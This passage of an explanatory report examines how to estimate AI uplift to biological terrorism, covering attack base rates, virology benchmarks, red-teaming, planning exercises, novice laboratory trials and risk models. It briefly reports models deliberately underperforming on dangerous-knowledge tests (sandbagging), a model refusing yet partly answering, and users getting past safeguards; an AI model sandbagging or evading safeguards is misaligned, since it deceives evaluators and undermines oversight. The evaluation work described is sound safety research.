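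Binder knows of 32 abandoned CBRN plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. He suggests that many people who carried out conventional attacks may have first considered CBRN weapons without anyone finding out.

START's researchers use only public sources, which affects where their cases come from. The United States accounts for 21% of the events and 35% of the identified individuals, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of American courts. The main database leaves out purely criminal cases, including four of the five toxin attacks aimed at American presidents since 2012.

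Counting rules can also change the totals. Investigators believe one man mailed more than 700 letters, many containing harmless powder, to American officials and others in the autumn of 2026, according to WHDH's *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026). A database could count the letters as more than 700 incidents, as one, or as none.

Attempts also come in waves. Binder links the main surges in CBRN attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and ISIS from 2014 to 2017. Chemical terrorism reached 32 incidents in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020–2021, according to *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*. The calculations for 50 years without an epidemic assumed the same risk every year. But an average risk of 1% could also come from ten dangerous years per century at 9.1% each and ninety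 calm years at 0.1% each. If the last 50 years were all calm, the chance of getting through them without an epidemic was 95% rather than 61%, so the absence of an epidemic is even weaker evidence about the risk in the next dangerous year.

Publicity might set off such a wave. Some studies have found that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to imitation, and Righetti thinks coverage of biological attacks, or of a new virus, might do the same. But COVID-19 does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

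### Two explanations for the quiet

The most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is technical difficulty. Aum Shinrikyo's failures support this explanation, since the cult had money and was willing to kill indiscriminately. Binder finds that people who pursue CBRN weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

The other explanation is that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax rather than anything contagious. But some doomsday cults and extreme environmentalists have welcomed the idea of mass death, and a lone attacker may have few supporters to protect.

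Both explanations can fit the same baseline risk but imply very different effects of AI. In this invented example, AI adds one percentage point to the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic.

| | Many try, nearly all fail | Few try, some succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 0.01 (one a century) |
| Chance that an attempt causes an epidemic | 0.01% | 10% |
| Yearly risk without AI | 0.1% | 0.1% |
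| Yearly risk with AI | About 10% | 0.11% |

The same help multiplies the risk by about 100 if many people already try, but raises it by a tenth if few do. With few people trying, even an AI tool that made every attempt succeed could raise the risk only to 1% a year.

That ceiling holds only if AI does not change the number of attempts. Some people may show no interest in biological weapons because they expect to fail. Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate of attempts among science graduates in his main AI scenario. If attempts in the right-hand column became ten times as common, the risk with AI would be 1.1% rather than 0.11%.

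A full count of failed attempts would do much to show which column is closer to the truth. The left-hand column implies about 300 attempts over 30 years, and the right-hand one probably none. The START database's 13 individual cases lie between the two. If the public record misses biological attempts at the rate some specialists believe it misses ricin cases, the true number could be nearly 400. But many of the people in the 13 cases may not have wanted to cause an epidemic. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed case histories for Righetti, estimates that only about 2.5 cases between 1970 and 2024 involved educated people who would have pursued a pandemic agent if they could. Righetti thinks that further public research will do little to narrow the estimate of the rate of attempts, but that government agencies with private records may be able to do more.

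## What tests of AI tools show about uplift

Almost all the evidence from tests of AI tools is about how many attempts at an attack would succeed, not how many people would make one. A developer can run a written exam on a new model overnight, while a laboratory trial takes months, so most of the available results come from written exams, which resemble an attack the least. Estimating risk from any kind of test requires extra assumptions, and written exams require the most.

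### Knowledge benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to different models. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. SecureBio, the non-profit that runs it, says the test has 322 questions and leaves out openly hazardous material. In April 2026 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the model that OpenAI released to selected organisations that June, compared with 22% for specialists.

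The marking makes the gap between the model and the specialists look larger than it is. To get a question right, a test-taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). If every list had five statements and errors were independent, the model's score of 54% would mean it judged about 88% of statements correctly (0.88⁵ is roughly 0.54), and the specialists' 22% would mean they judged about 74% correctly. The model's score is 2.4 times the specialists', but on these assumptions it would judge only 1.2 times as many statements correctly. The specialists also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, as they would at work.

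To infer uplift from a benchmark score, an assessor must assume that a user would ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out successfully, and that the user would have failed without it. The forecasting survey described earlier asked for forecasts conditional on performance on a troubleshooting test, so its experts had to make these assumptions themselves.

The comparison with specialists is also becoming less useful. Once a model outscores every expert tested, a higher score can't show how much closer the next model is to expert ability. On SecureBio's harder test, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, again above every expert tested.

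Small differences between published scores may mean little, because testers use different versions and set-ups. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Beam, lists 279 questions in the full Virology Capabilities Test rather than 322, and gives results only for the 107 that need no images. *Section 2*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 57.4%, which is higher than either OpenAI model's score but doesn't come from SecureBio's runs.

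Developers often leave out details needed to compare such scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked their reports against STREAM, a checklist for describing these tests. OpenAI's report on its model o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any benchmark.

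Refusals make the scores even harder to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer over 90% of the questions on another SecureBio test, which covers work with human pathogens, but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If a model answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 7 right, it scores 7% when refusals count as errors and 70% when they are left out. The 7% may reflect what an ordinary user would get, though a determined user might get more. The 70% may overstate the model's ability if it answered only the easier questions.

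### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how useful its answers would be to an attacker. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning two versions of GPT-5.5. They thought the model's caution about practical details probably limited its value to novices, but that it might help experienced people plan research. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift, but that people still had to make up for its poor judgement.

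These conversations reveal behaviour that a fixed exam can miss. In some of SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 refused to help but then gave a partly correct answer. A tester who only counted refusals would have recorded no assistance in those cases.

These tests have no comparison group doing the same work without the model, so "uplift" is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement. Experts who already know the answer have to imagine how much it would help someone who doesn't. They can overestimate the help, for example by overlooking background knowledge that a novice would lack, or underestimate it by dismissing advice as obvious when it would save a novice weeks.

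Turning the opinions into ratings makes them easier to compare but doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, covers expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and several automated tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the third-party notes, the red-teamers' median rating was 2 out of 4, labelled "force multiplier", and none of them gave the top rating. An assessor can't convert a 2 into a probability without knowing how often people succeeded when experts had given that rating, and nobody has that record.

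### Planning exercises

Planning exercises compare teams that write attack plans with a language model to teams that write them without one. Judges who don't take part in the planning grade the plans. The best-known example, RAND's 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack.

According to a summary by the training company AI CERTs, plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, on a nine-point scale of viability, than those written with the internet alone (p = 0.64). A difference at least that large would be common even if the models had no effect. In the same summary, teams using one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored 0.56 points lower. According to the news site DailyAI, no team produced a workable plan.

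RAND's conclusion about risk goes further than its measurements. The judges rated written plans, so the conclusion assumes that a better-rated plan is more likely to work and that planning was what held attackers back. If every plan would fail, a small change in the average rating may not change the risk. A model that helped one team in fifty reach a workable plan could matter a great deal but barely change the average. The study is also now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested were much weaker than today's.

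Righetti uses this kind of exercise to define one of his capability thresholds. An AI system reaches the threshold when it helps people write attack plans that an expert panel, similar to RAND's, judges satisfactory. This at least sets a fixed standard for the plans, rather than measuring only whether their average rating has risen.

Developers run similar trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards. In a later trial of written laboratory protocols, *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that participants using that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6. Users of the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, according to *Section 2*, so errors did not fall steadily from model to model. Either Opus 4.6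 was less helpful than Opus 4.5, or differences of about one error can arise from the choice of participants and other chance effects. No participant produced a complete protocol with Mythos Preview.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could solve difficult biology problems on a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did longer tasks, either with or without models. Most of them did one task, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest.

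The models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is 3.6 times the starting figure. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have taken them to about 81%, only 1.6 times the starting figure. An assessor who multiplied a success rate by 4.16 would overstate the uplift, especially if the starting rate were high.

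Novices showed no uplift on one long task, scoring 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave both groups the key scientific paper. If so, models help with such a task largely by finding the right source, and a user who already has it gains little. This explanation is uncertain because an accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task.

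These results are closer to a measure of uplift than a model's own score is, because people had to get the answers out of the model. But the study was small, and the written results came from the same ten people, who each answered several questions. The study also involved no laboratory work, so an assessor applying the fourfold gain to an attack would have to assume that people who answer questions better also do better in the laboratory.

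### A randomised laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest public evidence on that assumption. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. If all five of five attempts failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 45%, by the same reasoning as for 50 years without an epidemic.

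Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five harmless laboratory tasks without human guidance. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

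The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2% of that group) and five without (6.6%) completed them. Both rates were far lower than anyone had expected.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

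The p-value was 0.759, so if models made no difference, a trial like this would produce a result at least as favourable to them about three times in four. This is no evidence of a benefit, but nine successes among 153 people can provide little evidence either way.

Models looked more helpful on other measures. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. On one of these, growing and maintaining cells, 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and they did so about six days sooner. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks. The difference on the cell task was statistically significant only among people who had attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If models had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one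 false positive would be about 19%, assuming that the tests were independent.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result calls for some caution because they chose the analysis after the trial, but it uses far more of the data than just the nine completions.

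If the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the uplift follows a bell curve, the 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 implies roughly a 13% chance that uplift exceeds 2. The natural logarithms of the interval's ends are −0.30 and 0.96, and their midpoint, 0.33, corresponds to an uplift of 1.39. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 1.26/3.92, or 0.32. An uplift of 2 has a logarithm of 0.69, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the midpoint. As a check, the same curve gives an 85% chance that AI helps at all, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report.

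A 13% chance of a doubling is too large for a risk assessor to ignore, but the figure applies to a single task. An assessor can't treat 1.4 as the uplift for the whole sequence. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three stages, the combined uplift would be about 2.7. However, the number of people who completed all three core tasks shows no sign of such an effect.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

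Suppose AI really raised completion by 10 points, from 6.6% to 16.6%. How many people would a trial need to detect that? With the usual two-sided 5% limit on false positives and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number in each group is about

7.85 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.166 × 0.834) / 0.10² ≈ 157.

Each group would need about 171 participants under the standard Hong and colleagues used in planning, a one-sided test with a 90% chance of detection. Their groups were no more than about half that size. They had planned for a gain of more than 20 points, and they acknowledge that the trial produced too few successes. They calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

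A standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so a gain of 10 points would be hard to reconcile with the data, even though the trial was too small to detect one reliably. But a rise from 5% to 10% would fit within the interval, and it would double the risk from the people concerned if everything else stayed the same.

Ten points is also the gain that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, uses for his laboratory threshold. The trial provides no evidence that the models of mid-2025 had reached that threshold, though its tasks were not the ones in his definition. The result doesn't rule out a gain for experts, for people with more than eight weeks, or for novices using later models.

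The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The success rates may therefore overstate how often people would complete the whole process. The effect on the uplift estimate is less clear, because AI might help more or less with the omitted steps than with the tested ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* used its method to propose a numerical limit for cyberattacks but judged the evidence on biology too thin for one, and a single trial with nine completions adds little to that evidence.

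### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The low completion rates are relevant to an older argument about what stops people from making biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined past weapons programmes and argued that, besides written instructions and materials, their scientists needed skills acquired through practice and organisations in which people could share them. Kathleen Vogel, who sat on the advisory board of Hong and colleagues' trial, has criticised threat assessments for paying too little attention to how laboratory work is actually done. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson have made a related argument about tacit knowledge and the control of biological weapons.

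Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey (2025) reject the assumption that an attacker needs tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that can't be put into words. They cite people who did difficult technical work without formal training, including a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011. They argue that language models can already describe the important steps, and that safety assessments underestimate the risk when they rely on a lack of tacit knowledge to stop attackers.

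The two sides partly mean different things by "tacit". Some laboratory knowledge, such as what a particular failure usually means, is tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down, and a model can supply it. Other tacit knowledge is manual and visual skill, which a description can only partly convey. OpenAI lists one of its written benchmarks as a test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", but written questions can test only the first kind.

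The explosives example shows that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed, but it doesn't show how many others failed. It also comes from chemistry, and living material can be less predictable. The problems of a large weapons programme, meanwhile, may not predict those of a lone attacker, who has different aims and no organisation to manage.

Hong and colleagues' results partly support both sides. They had expected the cell task to be hard because it relies on skills usually learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the people with only the internet completed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that novices can learn some hands-on skills by watching. But very few people in either group finished the whole core sequence, although clear explanations of many of its steps were available.

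Future risk depends partly on why participants failed. On one task, people with models asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong materials. Better models could fix bad advice like this, but they would help much less if the main obstacle was handling delicate material correctly. Researchers can't tell these causes apart from completion rates alone. They could learn more by having a specialist classify each failed attempt as the result of wrong advice, misunderstood advice or poor execution.

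### When a test gives the wrong answer

Weak elicitation, or failing to get a model's best performance, can hide uplift. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, while novices using models scored 25.3%. The novices had better answers available than the ones they submitted. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped diagnose a problem.

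In the laboratory trial, the people who used models most did no better on the cell task than those who used them least. All of them had received four hours of training. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and asking more questions doesn't necessarily fix either problem. Future attackers may be better at using models than the volunteers of 2025 were, or future models may take less skill to use.

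A model that recognises it is being tested may refuse more often or deliberately do badly ("sandbagging"). Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that language models can underperform selectively on tests of dangerous knowledge when instructed to. Their study doesn't show that models do this unprompted, but if they might, a low score is weaker evidence of safety. Testers can compare a model's results on obvious tests with those on ordinary-looking work of similar difficulty. They can also ask for a version without trained refusals, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.6 Sol, though this doesn't remove every reason for a model to hold back.

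A test without safeguards measures what the model could do rather than what the public version would do. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models didn't report difficulty getting past safeguards. This doesn't mean they all found it easy, because some may never have met a refusal and others may not have mentioned one.

Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that could make them either less or more likely to succeed. The laboratory participants received hourly pay, could not study the tasks at home, and could not ask anyone for help. An attacker might have years, a stronger motive and a knowledgeable friend. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and no reason to hide, and most were students, half of them in a biological science. Nobody knows which differences matter more, so the trial's success rates can't be used as estimates for attackers. The ratio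 between the groups' success rates may apply to attackers better, because some of these differences affect both groups alike, but this is also an assumption. For instance, if attackers are better than students at spotting bad advice, they will gain more from the same model.

### Scoring biological design tools

Biological design tools lack uplift trials of this kind, so assessors often score them instead. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, ranks tools by their potential for misuse and their accessibility. Scoring lets assessors decide which of hundreds of tools deserve a closer look.

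In a simple, invented version of the scoring, experts rate each tool from 1 to 5 for what it could contribute to misuse and from 1 to 5 for how easily an outsider could obtain and run it, then multiply the two ratings. A powerful tool that only its developers can use might score 5 × 1 = 5, and a weak one that anybody can download might score 1 × 5 = 5. The tools pose different problems despite their equal scores. If the powerful tool leaked, its score would immediately rise to 25, but the weak tool's score can't rise unless someone improves the tool.

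The scores are also only ranks. A tool that scores 20 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 10, because nobody has shown that the step from 4 to 5 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2. An assessor who used the scores as multipliers in a risk calculation would be treating ranks as measurements. Estimating marginal risk from a score would still require knowing who could use the tool, how much it would improve their chances and what else they could use instead.

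General language models are making the accessibility ratings less reliable. SecureBio tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. On average, the rebuilt tools reached 82% of the originals' published performance. If this result holds for the tools that worry assessors most, keeping a tool's code private offers less protection than its rating implies, at least once a detailed paper is public.

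Agents may also reduce the skill needed to run the tools. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Mythos Preview designed proteins for 15 harmless targets with little human involvement. When it worked on one target at a time, 35.1% of its designs succeeded. Success rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so an assessor who tested only one or two could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the overall rate.

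The 35.1% measures performance, not uplift. A trial could measure uplift on the same harmless targets by giving specialists and novices the usual design tools, randomly assigning some of each group an agent as well, and testing their designs in the laboratory. Comparing specialists with and without an agent would show whether agents improve on what experts can already do. The same comparison among novices would show whether agents let them do specialist work. Until someone runs such a trial, estimates of either effect will rest on expert judgement.

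## Combining the evidence in a risk model

To estimate yearly risk from the result of an uplift trial, an assessor needs a model that combines the result with estimates of what the trial can't measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often an attack would spread.

### Six quantities multiplied together

The model behind Righetti's estimates of 0.15% and 1.0% a year multiplies six quantities:

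- *Number of actors:* the people with a given level of education and enough money to try.
- *Laboratory success:* the share of them who could complete the laboratory stage under good conditions.
- *Operational success:* the share of those people who would also get past practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection.
- *Intent:* the share who would make a serious attempt in a given year, which he estimates from reference classes.
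- *Escalation:* the chance that a completed attack kills more than 10,000 people.
- *Deaths:* the toll if it does.

Multiplying the first three inputs gives the number of people who could carry out an attack. Intent turns that into an expected number of attacks a year, escalation turns it into the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the last input turns it into a death toll.

Righetti runs the calculation separately for biology PhDs with laboratory training, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field ("science graduates"), and everyone else. He considers the evidence good for the number of actors and the death toll, but poor for laboratory success, intent and escalation.

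Even the better inputs need some judgement. The estimate of science graduates starts with the 435,000 people who earn such a degree each year in the United States. It multiplies this by 25 to include earlier graduates (45 years' worth, scaled down because fewer people took these degrees in the past and some have lost their skills), by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The product is about 23 million, and the model uses 20 million.

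### Working the model by hand

For biology PhDs without AI, the calculation is

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × (0.3 / 1,000,000) × 0.20 ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12% a year. The table does the same for all three groups. Arrows mark the inputs that Righetti changes in his main AI scenario, in which 10 percentage points more science graduates can complete the laboratory stage and AI also helps with operational planning.

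| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

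The total risk is 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. His computer simulation gives 0.15% and 1.05%. Without AI, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, even though there are more than 100 times as many science graduates. With AI, the graduates account for 60% and the PhDs for about 20%.

The report is inconsistent about some of these figures. The results table labels the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but in the detailed estimates nearly the same numbers are success rates. Taking the label literally would raise the total with AI to 2.7%, far from the simulated 1.05%. For the two less expert groups, the report gives operational success as 33% in its summary and 50% in its text. Using 50% would bring the totals to 0.20% and 2.0%. The 20% for escalation comes from three narrower probabilities of 40%, 50% and 80%, but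 their product is 16%. Using 16% would bring the totals to 0.13% and 0.91%.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, but they matter to anyone quoting the result to two decimal places. Righetti's web summary gives another pair of figures, 0.1% and 0.6%, which match his reviewers' medians rather than his own.

### Where the sevenfold increase comes from

The risk rises sevenfold in this scenario, but an uplift trial could confirm only part of that increase. Making the changes one at a time shows which part a trial could test.

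| Change, added to those above it | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biology PhDs' laboratory success doubles, and everyone else's rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Intent doubles among science graduates and everyone else | 1.14% |

Righetti's capability threshold includes only the rise from 1% to 11%. If a trial found exactly that gain and nothing else changed, the risk would roughly triple. He infers the gains for PhDs and everyone else by reasoning that an AI system that helps graduates this much would probably help other people too. Trials with those groups could check this.

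No test measures the assumed doubling of intent, which accounts for people who would try only if they expected to succeed. Doubling is plausible, but so are other values. The total would be 0.69% if intent didn't change and about 4.7% if it rose tenfold.

The share of the increase attributed to intent depends on the order in which the changes are applied. Doubling intent adds 0.45 percentage points if applied last but only 0.04 if applied first, because few people in the two less expert groups can succeed without AI. The ratios also depend on the order, because intent doubles for only two of the three groups. In the table's order, the three changes multiply the risk by about 2.9, 1.45 and 1.65, but doubling intent first would multiply it by only about 1.26. An assessor who divides up an increase this way should therefore state the order.

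The table doesn't include AI's help with operational planning because Righetti leaves the rate of operational success unchanged. He assumes that two effects roughly cancel. AI makes planning easier, but the people it gets through the laboratory stage are less exceptional than those who got through without it. The risk with AI would be 2.0% if the planning help were stronger and raised operational success from 26% to 50% for the two less expert groups, and 0.69% if the second effect were stronger and halved the rate to 13%.

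### Simulation, medians and means

The hand calculation uses one value for each input, although Righetti is very unsure of most of them. For example, his range for biology PhDs' intent runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. He uses Monte Carlo simulation to carry this uncertainty through to the result. He gives each input a distribution, which specifies how likely each possible value is. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies the values, records the answer, and repeats this 100,000 times.

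For biology PhDs, one run might draw 150,000 people, 30% laboratory success, 60% operational success, an intent of 0.1 per million and 15% escalation, which gives 0.04% a year. Another run might draw 200,000 people, 25%, 70%, 1.5 per million and 25% for the same inputs, which gives 1.3% a year. The computer then sorts all 100,000 answers by size. The middle one is the median, and the 5,000th and 95,000th are the ends of the 90% credible interval.

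Running the simulation more times makes these figures steadier but adds no information about terrorism. The interval reflects only the ranges the assessor entered, not the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. It will also be too narrow if the inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction but the simulation draws them independently. For example, if public records miss many attempts, all three intent rates are probably too low.

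The simulation also raises the question of which single number to report. In guidance for his reviewers, Righetti imagines an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. Nine times out of ten, the toll is no more than 100,000. The mean is nevertheless about 1.05 million, because the worst case alone contributes 1 million. (The guidance gives the mean as 1.4 million, but the figures it lists add up to 1.05 million.)

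"Expected deaths" normally refers to the mean. Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI, with a 90% interval from 146 to 35,000. But he describes the same 2,000 as the median in his discussion of sensitivity and in the caption of his summary chart. The mean must be higher, because the distribution has a long upper tail.

A rough mean can be worked out from the published interval, although it is not a figure that he reports. Suppose the distribution is lognormal. The natural logarithms of 146 and 35,000 are 4.98 and 10.46, and a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 5.48/3.29, or 1.67. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times *e* raised to half the square of that number:

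2,000 × *e*^(1.67²/2) ≈ 8,000 deaths a year.

Fitting the curve to the interval alone, without using the reported median, gives about 9,000.

For the AI scenario, Righetti reports 14,000 deaths, with an interval from about 1,200 to 305,000. The same calculation gives a mean near 58,000, so AI would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year rather than 12,000. At his value of $8.75 million per life, the added harm would be more than $400 billion a year rather than $100 billion. These means are less reliable than the medians because about half of each comes from the top 5% of outcomes, where the shape of the curve is assumed. A cap on the worst epidemics would lower both means.

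His yearly probability of 0.15% is almost certainly a median too. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year should give the epidemic a 1% chance, which is the mean of the two. Assuming a lognormal distribution, his range for the baseline risk has a mean of about 0.35%. Multiplying that by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 8,600 deaths a year, which agrees with the other estimate. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750, which is neither a median nor a mean, because it combines a median probability with a figure close to the mean of his range for deaths.

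The rarest events greatly affect the estimated average death toll. Most of the estimates Righetti compares, which draw mainly on natural epidemics, imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. When he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

In his last scenario, which relies on this part of the model, AI also helps an attacker find a more dangerous agent, so he raises escalation to 30% and the average toll to 10 million. The simulated probability of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the median number of deaths rises from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

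### When one success makes the next more likely

Assessors can multiply the probabilities of successive steps as long as each is a conditional probability, meaning the chance that someone who has passed the earlier steps will also pass that one. They get the wrong result when they use the chance for people in general.

Suppose that 10% of the people who attempt a two-step task are highly able and pass each step 80% of the time, while the other 90% pass each step 5% of the time. The share who pass both steps is 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 6.6%. Multiplying the overall pass rate for each step, 12.5%, by itself gives only 1.6%. The product is too low because almost two-thirds of the people who pass the first step are highly able, so their chance of passing the second step as a group is 53%, not 12.5%. With a third step of the same kind, the true figure would be 5.1%, about 26 times the simple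 product of 0.2%.

Righetti warned his reviewers about this error, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who divide an event into many steps may forget to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier steps succeeded, and may hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. Both habits make the final figure too low.

Dependence between the steps also changes the effect of AI. If AI gives everyone in the example an 80% chance at the first step and no help with the second, the people who reach the second step are a representative sample of everyone who started, so their chance of passing it falls from 53% to 12.5%. The share who pass both steps rises from 6.6% to 10%. An assessor who kept the old 53% would predict that 42% would pass both. Ignoring dependence understates the baseline risk, but assuming that the conditional probability measured without AI still holds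 with AI overstates the uplift.

Righetti uses judgement rather than a formula to account for the link between laboratory and operational success. His evidence suggests about 20% operational success for novices in general, and he raises that figure because people who can complete the laboratory stage are probably unusually capable and determined. The size of the adjustment isn't clear, since his table uses 26% and his text says 50%. He also notes that no adjustment would be needed if people passed the laboratory stage mainly by luck. One of his reviewers remarked that a good scientist may be terrible at secrecy, in which case laboratory success could make operational success less likely.

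Laboratory success also depends on persistence. In the survey Righetti draws on, the median forecaster gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles, so only about 8% of those who put in a month would continue for a year. Even so, the survey implies that people who put in at least a year account for 63% of the graduates' overall chance of success. To raise the overall rate substantially, AI would have to help people who now give up after three to six months. The eight-week laboratory trial described earlier was too short to show how either group would do.

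### Steps with more than one route

A simple product also assumes that every step has only one route. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, distinguishes steps that must all succeed from steps that someone can complete in several ways. If a step has three independent routes and each works 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 49%.

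Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a chain understates the risk if some steps can be completed in several ways and the assessor considers only one. For example, if four steps have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 50% and 20%, the product is 1%. If both of the 20% steps have three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, the probability of completing each of those steps is about 49%, and the product is about 6%. Anterola and colleagues think that two of the six stages in their biological model have alternative routes.

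This correction can also be too large, because the 49% assumes that the routes fail for unrelated reasons and that the person has time to try them all. If a lack of skill makes all three fail together, three routes are little better than one. Dependence raises the chance of passing a series of required steps but lowers the benefit of alternatives. Anterola and colleagues leave both questions open for biology and think the answers probably differ between novices and expert teams.

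A safeguard also reduces risk more when it blocks the only route through a step, because that stops everyone. If a step has three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, blocking one lowers the chance that at least one works only from 49% to 36%.

When every step must succeed, the existing success rate at a step limits how much AI help with that step can raise the overall chance of success. Perfect help could multiply the overall chance by at most 1.25 at a step people already pass 80% of the time, but by 50 at a step they pass 2% of the time. Anterola and colleagues say that AI in biology has so far helped mostly with information, while the hardest steps depend on physical work and practical skill. They regard this protection as temporary because laboratory automation and biological design tools are already starting to weaken it.

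### A minimum standard for cyberattacks but not for biology

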